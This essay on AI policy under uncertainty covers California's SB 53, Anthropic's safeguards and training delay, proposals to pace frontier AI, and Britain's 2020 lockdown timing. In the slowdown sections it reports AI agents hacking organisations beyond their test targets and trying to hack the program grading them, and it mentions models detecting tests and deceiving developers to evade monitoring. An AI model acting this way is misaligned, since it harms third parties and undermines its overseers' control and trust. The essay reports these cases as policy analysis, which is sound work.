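| A report on each new model | All, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
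| A report of any critical safety incident | All | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office, or in an emergency an authority such as the police |

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

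SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. Companies may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer must follow its own framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large".

### What the law leaves out

The law sets no standard for what the framework must contain. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains, companies only have to describe whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's proposed requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

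The committee lists changes that legislators made to an earlier version of SB 53 to satisfy its opponents:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They made risk assessments of internal models confidential.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

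The second law imposed fewer duties than the first bill, even though the evidence of danger had grown during the year of study. New evidence about the risks therefore can't explain the change, and the committee's account suggests that politics explains much of it. The narrower bill, SB 53, did win broader support, and the Senate first passed it by 37 votes to 0.

In an earlier analysis, the committee explained that the audit requirement would start in 2030 because the AI auditing industry was too small and needed time to grow. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, audits from 2030 would have come too late to check the company that built it. But a firm legal deadline would have given auditors a reason to start hiring in 2025. Without one, a legislature that decides in 2027 that it needs audits will have to wait for the industry to grow.

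### The first year

In 2026, the public could see only part of the information produced under SB 53. Companies had to publish their frameworks and model reports, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027, when the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due.

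It is also hard to tell how much of the published material exists because of the law. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. For those companies, the main change is that they now risk a penalty if they stop publishing or ignore what they have published.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report suggests that disclosure is much more useful when someone outside the company checks it. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to allow that review. The law requires a company to say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require the company to involve any. The company may also redact trade secrets, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can and keeps the originals for five years.

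The incident rules have a more serious weakness as a source of early warning. A stolen model or a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most near misses therefore go unreported, although they are the evidence a legislature most needs to act before anyone is hurt.

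SB 53 also provides little information to people who forecast when powerful AI will arrive. Companies do not have to publish the kinds of internal records that METR used for its November estimate. The summaries of internal risk might mention faster AI research, but the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues called California's problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

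This problem is broader than Ma's catch-22, which is about when powerful AI will come. A legislature that knew the exact date would still have to find out whether the AI would be dangerous and whether a given rule would help. With better timelines, Newsom would have known how much time he had to study SB 1047, but not whether $100 million was the right threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same dilemma but emphasizes the risk that early action can entrench ineffective measures. A useless rule does limited harm if legislators repeal it after two years, but if they can't remove it, it may also block a better one. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about wild land implies that a rule needs stronger evidence when it is hard to undo.

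The 2025 edition describes two kinds of early warning system that might ease the dilemma. The first requires developers to take stated precautions when new evidence of risk appears. The second requires them to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so they bear the consequences of missing evidence because they can't release the model without it. SB 53 contains a weak version of the first. Large developers must publish their danger thresholds and say what they will do when a model crosses them, but they choose both the thresholds and the response.

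### Whether demanding evidence delays it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that legislators who insist on strong evidence before they regulate may never get it, because AI companies hold much of it. When Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later see the document.

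They add that a clean record is poor evidence about an unprecedented disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. They also compare the letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Newsom against SB 1047 with testimony from the 1960s against regulating tobacco, which also called for more evidence first.

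Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry process regulation, because those rules produce the missing evidence and cost companies little.

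Newsom's objection to the threshold in SB 1047 is weaker when applied to a law that only requires companies to file documents. Cost and computing power are crude guides to danger, so a ban based on them could do real damage. With a filing requirement, a badly placed threshold mostly means that some firms do unnecessary paperwork. SB 53 kept a computing threshold, and Newsom signed it.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the US federal government had fully adopted one, a national AI safety institute. SB 53 clearly includes about five: risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, descriptions of security, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It does not require companies to register models with the state, report on their effects after release, or disclose how much computing power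 they have. It also does not let courts judge a company's safety practices against those of its competitors, which Casper and colleagues think would push all of them to improve.

A good objection to the tobacco comparison is that researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, which the companies hid or disputed, while nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. A person who asks for more evidence about AI may simply be unpersuaded. Process rules produce evidence only if officials have the time and skill to read what companies send them. Because the companies write the documents, a disclosure law by itself does little to remove the bias that Casper and colleagues complain about. Outside audits would do more, so their removal from SB 53 is an especially serious loss.

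### Evidence as a guide to action

Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, which argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt any policy that commits them heavily. Casper and colleagues also complain that the article did not disclose ties between five of the 17 and AI businesses. A note added later to the article says that several of the 17 had unlisted affiliations, but doesn't name the firms. Such ties are a good reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't refute it.

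The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends several of the measures on Casper's list. They differ over restrictions on what companies may build or release. For these, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to consider marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. This is sensible, because a model that repeats information already available in libraries is a poor reason to restrict research, and legislators who skip the comparison could focus on the wrong danger.

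Supporters of evidence-based policy, including Bommasani, also recommend that governments make conditional commitments, agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response. People who expect AI to become dangerous in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can both accept such a commitment, because the first group thinks it will soon apply and the second thinks it will impose no burden for decades.

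Someone has to recognise the evidence in time, which is difficult. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. If a government needs two years to organise a response, the rule has to come into force on signs that appear two years before the danger. The evidence will be even weaker then, so requiring a high standard of proof means responding late.

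### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restricting anyone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species with its own plans. They favour building resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm from many sources, over policies that depend on a forecast. For example, more secure software protects hospitals from human hackers as well as from AI, and checks on who buys dangerous biological materials would be useful even if AI never improved again.

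Suppose that for 15 units, the cost of the emergency programme in the earlier example, the government could instead set up a resilience programme that prevents a loss of 40 if timelines are short and 20 if they are long. With p as the probability of short timelines, it is worth

40p + 20(1 − p) − 15 = 5 + 20p

This is positive for any value of p, so the government can justify the programme without a forecast. If it can afford only one of the two programmes, it still needs a rough estimate of p. The two are worth the same at a 25% chance of short timelines. At 20%, the resilience programme is worth 9 and the emergency programme 5, while at 40% they are worth 13 and 25.

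In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation based on the premise that AI will transform society, but that people and institutions, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and opponents of AI who try to preserve institutions exactly as they are. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but that alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is only one of many defences, of which resilience is the most neglected.

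Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they are testing for it. Most such tests use tasks that a computer can mark, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on these tasks and its results on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is compatible with METR's November estimate, which was for well-specified tasks, but it gives reason to doubt that the same acceleration applies to research as a whole. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, to get early warning if they are wrong.

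So this position also includes a forecast that slow human institutions will hold back AI's effects. This is plausible for medicine or law, where trials, regulators and professional habits slow the adoption of new tools. But slow institutions give less protection against an AI that causes harm from inside the company that built it, before anyone else has adopted it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment.

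Resilience also takes time to build. Securing a country's software or reforming its institutions could take a decade. If the programme in the example were so slow that it prevented a loss of only 10 under short timelines, it would produce a net loss of 5 in that case and be worth having only if p were below 50%. Resilience is worthwhile under many forecasts, but it may help least under short timelines, the forecast that worries people most.

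### How far disclosure escapes the dilemma

People who otherwise disagree about AI tend to agree on disclosure. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and others, supports transparency from developers, independent audits and more capacity for governments to track AI. This agreement is some evidence against Ma's doubt that robust plans exist in AI governance. A disclosure law imposes little burden if timelines are long and helps officials if they are short.

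The emergency-programme example gives an idea of how much such a law could add. At a 20% chance of short timelines, the government could afford to wait about 14 months for a study that was right 70% of the time. Suppose that disclosure rules cost 1 and make the study right 80% of the time. If delay loses a share d of the programme's benefit, waiting is now worth

0.16 × 100 × (1 − d) − 0.32 × 15 − 1 = 10.2 − 16d

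Acting at once is worth 5, so waiting is better if d is below about 0.33. If the programme's benefit falls evenly to zero over five years, that allows a delay of between 19 and 20 months. The disclosure rules give the government roughly five more months of useful study. If the study takes two years, the government should start the programme now, with or without the rules.

These numbers are invented, and the real improvement in forecasts from SB 53 is probably smaller, because companies don't have to report on the pace of their research and most near misses go unrecorded. The legislature could easily fix both problems. It could also bring back the audits, with an earlier start date.

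Disclosure may prevent some harm directly. A company that has to publish its safety plan may write a better one, and an employee with legal protection may report a danger that managers would have ignored. But SB 53 allows a company to release a model that it finds could help someone build a weapon, as long as the company states the risk accurately and its own framework allows the release.

A light law could also make a stronger one less likely. In 1966 American cigarette packets began to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line because it was milder than the alternatives, and Bommasani and colleagues think that stronger warnings would have changed more smokers' habits. SB 53 already stops cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But the state's Department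 of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature stated in the act that it may need to pass further laws.

If the legislature could not have passed anything stronger, SB 53 was clearly better than more study alone. It would be a poor substitute for safeguards that the legislature could have passed and that would take years to set up. If powerful AI arrives before the next law, Californians will depend mainly on what the companies choose to do.

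## Anthropic: safeguards and a training delay without proof of danger

Anthropic has twice taken expensive precautions without waiting for proof of danger. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. This decision followed a rule that Anthropic had already written. In November 2026 it announced that it had postponed training its next model. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's managers relied largely on their own judgement.

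### Deciding before the pressure starts

A conditional commitment lets a company decide what counts as a sign of danger and how to respond when no product launch depends on those decisions. Managers still have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, but they don't have to work out the right response while racing competitors.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading AI companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The policy borrows the idea of safety levels from American biological laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes the two levels that mattered in 2025. An AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could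 substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. If a model reaches ASL-3, Anthropic has to protect its code better and block dangerous answers. If it can't do this immediately, it has to weaken the model, postpone its release or find some other stopgap.

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release, a decision he called painful. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

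By the reasoning of the emergency-programme example, Anthropic was right to study first. The tests took only days and could change the decision, and the public couldn't misuse the model during that time.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Three months later, tests of Claude Opus 4 were less reassuring. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with help from Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. According to Obsolete, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

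Building a weapon takes much more than a good written plan, and the trial couldn't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic had ruled out ASL-3 capabilities for every earlier model, but concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

Those safeguards included filters that check conversations for help with weapons. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, which inconveniences biologists. In a test that Anthropic published a few months earlier, such filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Tighter security against theft also slows some of the staff's work.

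Anthropic treated doubt about whether its model was safe as a reason to apply safeguards. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to do without them, who had to show that the model was safe. If Anthropic had required proof of danger instead, the same doubt would have been a reason to release the model without safeguards.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the safeguards impose a loss of 2 units and prevent a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous. They are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 4%. If the tests leave that probability at 30%, a company that waits for proof accepts an expected loss of 15 to avoid a loss of 2. Anthropic could also relax the filters later if they proved unnecessary, but it could not recover a stolen model.

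The decision concerned a model that already existed, so it did not depend on a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. But the same rule would be far more disruptive if it required the company to stop training, because an ambiguous test would then halt its main work. Ambiguous results are likely to become more common as models get better at detecting tests.

### How the promises changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Its policy of 14 May 2025 gave general thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the levels had referred to sets of safeguards since a revision in October 2024. The company disclosed the change in a marked-up document but omitted it from its main list of revisions.

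Some revision is unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 could know which tests would be useful two years later. But a conditional commitment is attractive mainly because it binds the company when keeping it is inconvenient, and it is much less attractive if the company can rewrite it alone. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It now relies more on published risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low.

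Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and follow another. Only the SB 53 framework is enforceable, so anything found only in the company's own policy remains voluntary.

The most important threshold in autumn 2026 was for AI doubling the pace of Anthropic's research, and Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed it. When Amodei announced the training delay in November, he did not present it as a response to a crossed threshold. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. It was responsible of the company to raise its standard when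 it judged that it should, but this gives outsiders little idea of what it will do next time.

### From an option to slow down to a slowdown

Anthropic began arguing publicly for a slowdown in June 2026. Quartz reported that its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wanted a way for AI companies and governments to slow or pause development together. They argued that AI might soon design its own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Scientific American reported that some critics were unconvinced, and that the size of the industry's data centres would make a slowdown hard to monitor (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

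On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,000 people signed it, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

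Creating an option requires much less evidence than using it. In the emergency-programme example, it was worth spending 2 units on groundwork during a study that would otherwise have taken too long. Mowshowitz makes a similar case for the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that if governments and companies don't prepare, they will either fail to coordinate or do it by much worse means. In its response to the letter, OpenAI accepted that the world might someday need to pace AI.

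By September, Amodei wanted companies to start, for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

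He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he believed, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a version of Ord's nearsightedness argument, and it implies that an extra year is worth more later than earlier.

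KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack that companies disclosed that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Meta's Muse had hacked one. At the end of September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

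The incidents show that companies were losing control of models they already had, which is better evidence than any forecast. But they happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, so the models' makers had told them to hack something, though not those targets. The damage was small, and Amodei could not test his estimate of what a stronger swarm could do within a year.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

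### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

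Anthropic planned to use the extra weeks for safety and security. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work, after dozens had already moved. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

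As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project added these measures to its model. Lifland reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and existing models keep working on better methods, and a training run that starts in January can use what they have found since November.

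A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the best model Anthropic already has. If the company has to work without the new model for 42 days, it loses 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. It would lose the full 42 days only if all research stopped. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research would win back some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly.

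The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. If a company always has to do its research with an older model, its progress falls a little further behind with each generation. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model for superintelligence, a later milestone than Lifland's.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
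|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

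All of these come from a model that failed its test in November, so they are useful mainly for comparing the measures with one another. Even the longest is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped to gain a "year or two".

However, Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the new model and improve its alignment, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure either benefit. Because nobody can steal a model before it exists, the security staff get the full six weeks to prepare, even if the delay slows overall AI progress by only days.

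### Slowing down to gain time

A slowdown would ease Ma's dilemma by giving people more time both to improve their forecasts and to act on them.

Most of the benefit of a slowdown would go to action. In the emergency-programme example, the government had five years, and it was worth waiting up to about 14 months for the 70% study. If a slowdown stretched the five years to six, that limit would rise by only three months, to about 17, but a programme that takes two years to set up would have an extra year to do its work.

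But a slowdown is itself an action, so someone has to justify it before the better forecast exists. Even a successful slowdown would do some harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured in time.

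A larger slowdown requires stronger evidence. One company can postpone one training run on a suspicion of danger, since the delay mostly hurts that company. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would affect almost everyone, so it requires much stronger evidence that the danger is large and that the extra years would reduce it.

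Some ways of slowing down depend less on the forecast. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would slow research a great deal if AI is improving itself rapidly, because a nine-month-old model would be far behind the best one. Otherwise the old model would be nearly as good, and the rule would do little harm. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen can accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. Auditors would still have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research, and companies would have a reason to call their work something else.

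### Choosing the sign of danger

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a new kind of conditional commitment in November 2026. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

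In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return. But Kaplan objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives some of the figures, with loss shown alongside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

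| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model. If companies agreed to limit only loss, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to pursue high scores. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators working at the companies.

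Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think the limit would do some good but less than other measures. They point out that companies could game it. For instance, a model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text less well but could still be extremely capable.

Legal thresholds can also become outdated. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which SB 53 starts to apply. A developer that had only trained models below that threshold would fall outside the law.

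Amodei would instead let the government block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This targets the danger more directly, but someone has to judge whether the safety is good enough. In August the AI Futures Project had said that the ideal system was probably to limit assessed risk. Its example limit was a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. By December Lifland and the rest of the group preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because inspectors can measure computing power, while the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes.

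### Whose interests a slowdown serves

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Clark in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example with requirements that only large firms can afford. Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's plan in November 2026. Albergotti (2025) had replied to the first accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writing that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say about the danger.

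Sincere people can still propose rules that help their own company. A company seeking protection would hardly want some parts of Amodei's plan, which would let states pass stricter laws than Congress does and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the rules. But Anthropic could more easily afford the tests and risk assessments than a small competitor could, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve its lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

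Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He agrees that the race is dangerous and concludes that the industry should not be allowed to police itself. Amodei replied in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The two agree on this point, which supports a law rather than a faster race.

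The training delay is more open to suspicion because outsiders can't check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, which it listed as a business risk. It also released two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage of its normal cycle.

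Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Part of the rise may be due to index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would be illegal. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates and the reasons, but Mowshowitz notes that the companies have not yet given evaluators all the access they were promised.

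Competition with China is the objection Amodei takes most seriously. He opposes a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

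This estimate depends on how much China gains by following the US. If Chinese researchers could make progress on their own, the US could still lose its lead during a long slowdown. This objection is weak against the measures Anthropic has taken, however. If the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, it uses up at most about 1% or 2% of a six-month lead.

Other critics think Anthropic has done far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the driver needs to stop, and Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that the most dangerous stage is six generations of Claude away, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would total 12 weeks.

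Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, but only 60% when a competitor does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by up to 20 points. But every company can choose numbers that favour itself. If three companies each believe that they are the careful one, all three will carry on, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. A law that binds all three at once could solve that problem, which a voluntary delay can't.

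## Britain in March 2020: a similar choice whose outcome is known

Nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's delay was long enough, because the danger is still in the future. Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown was a similar decision, and its results are known. In March 2020 ministers had poor data and a warning of mass deaths, based on a model whose code was not public, and the epidemic kept growing while they decided.

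### From the first meeting to the lockdown

SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* by Heather Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic. Ministers moved more slowly. The inquiry called February "a lost month", according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair any of the government's emergency meetings that month, and work slowed during the school holiday.

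By 2 March the government's advisers had Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a table comparing how combinations of measures such as closing schools and isolating the sick would affect cases, deaths and demand for hospital beds. England's first Covid-19 death came on 5 March. A week later the government told people with a fever or a persistent cough to stay at home.

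At that point the official count was 590 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that these numbers looked small, and that part of his job was to make people at the centre of government understand the urgency. But the scientists were also underestimating the epidemic. According to Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, containment had failed by 12 March, and the experts did not advise a change because they didn't know how far the virus had spread. Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

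By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as the advisers had thought. On 16 March the government asked people to keep their distance from one another, and whole households to stay at home if one member fell ill. Imperial College published its forecast, Report 9, the same day. The compulsory lockdown followed on 23 March.

### Why a week mattered

An article in UnHerd sets out the simplest calculation. Infections were doubling about every 3.5 days in March, so a week's delay allowed two doublings. In general, if infections double every D days, a week multiplies them by

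2^(7/D)

which is 5 for a doubling time of three days, 4 for three and a half, and 3.4 for four. A lockdown that stopped the growth a week earlier would have stopped it at about a quarter of the infections, and would have led to about a quarter of the deaths.

The same arithmetic suggests that the official count missed nearly all infections. About 1% of infected people died, typically some three weeks after catching the virus, so ten deaths by 12 March pointed to roughly 1,000 infections around 20 February. Six doublings in three weeks would bring that to 64,000 by 12 March, compared with the 590 that doctors had confirmed.

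According to SAGE's minutes for 16 March, however, cases might be doubling every five to six days. With a doubling time of 5.5 days, the estimate for 12 March falls from 64,000 to about 14,000, and a week's delay multiplies infections by only 2.4. This error, like Cotra's largest, was in a growth rate, and advisers who believed the slower rate would have thought they had more time than they did.

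UnHerd points out that the calculation is very simple. It assumes that infections would have kept doubling at the same rate until the lockdown, but the advice of 16 March had already changed how people behaved, and some had acted before the government did. In Prospect's *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll?* (2020), a science writer says he took his children out of school a week before the lockdown. The fourfold difference therefore applies to moving everything a week earlier, including the voluntary measures. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled that change and found 74% fewer confirmed cases in England by 1 June, almost exactly the three-quarters that the simple calculation gives.

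### What Report 9 got wrong

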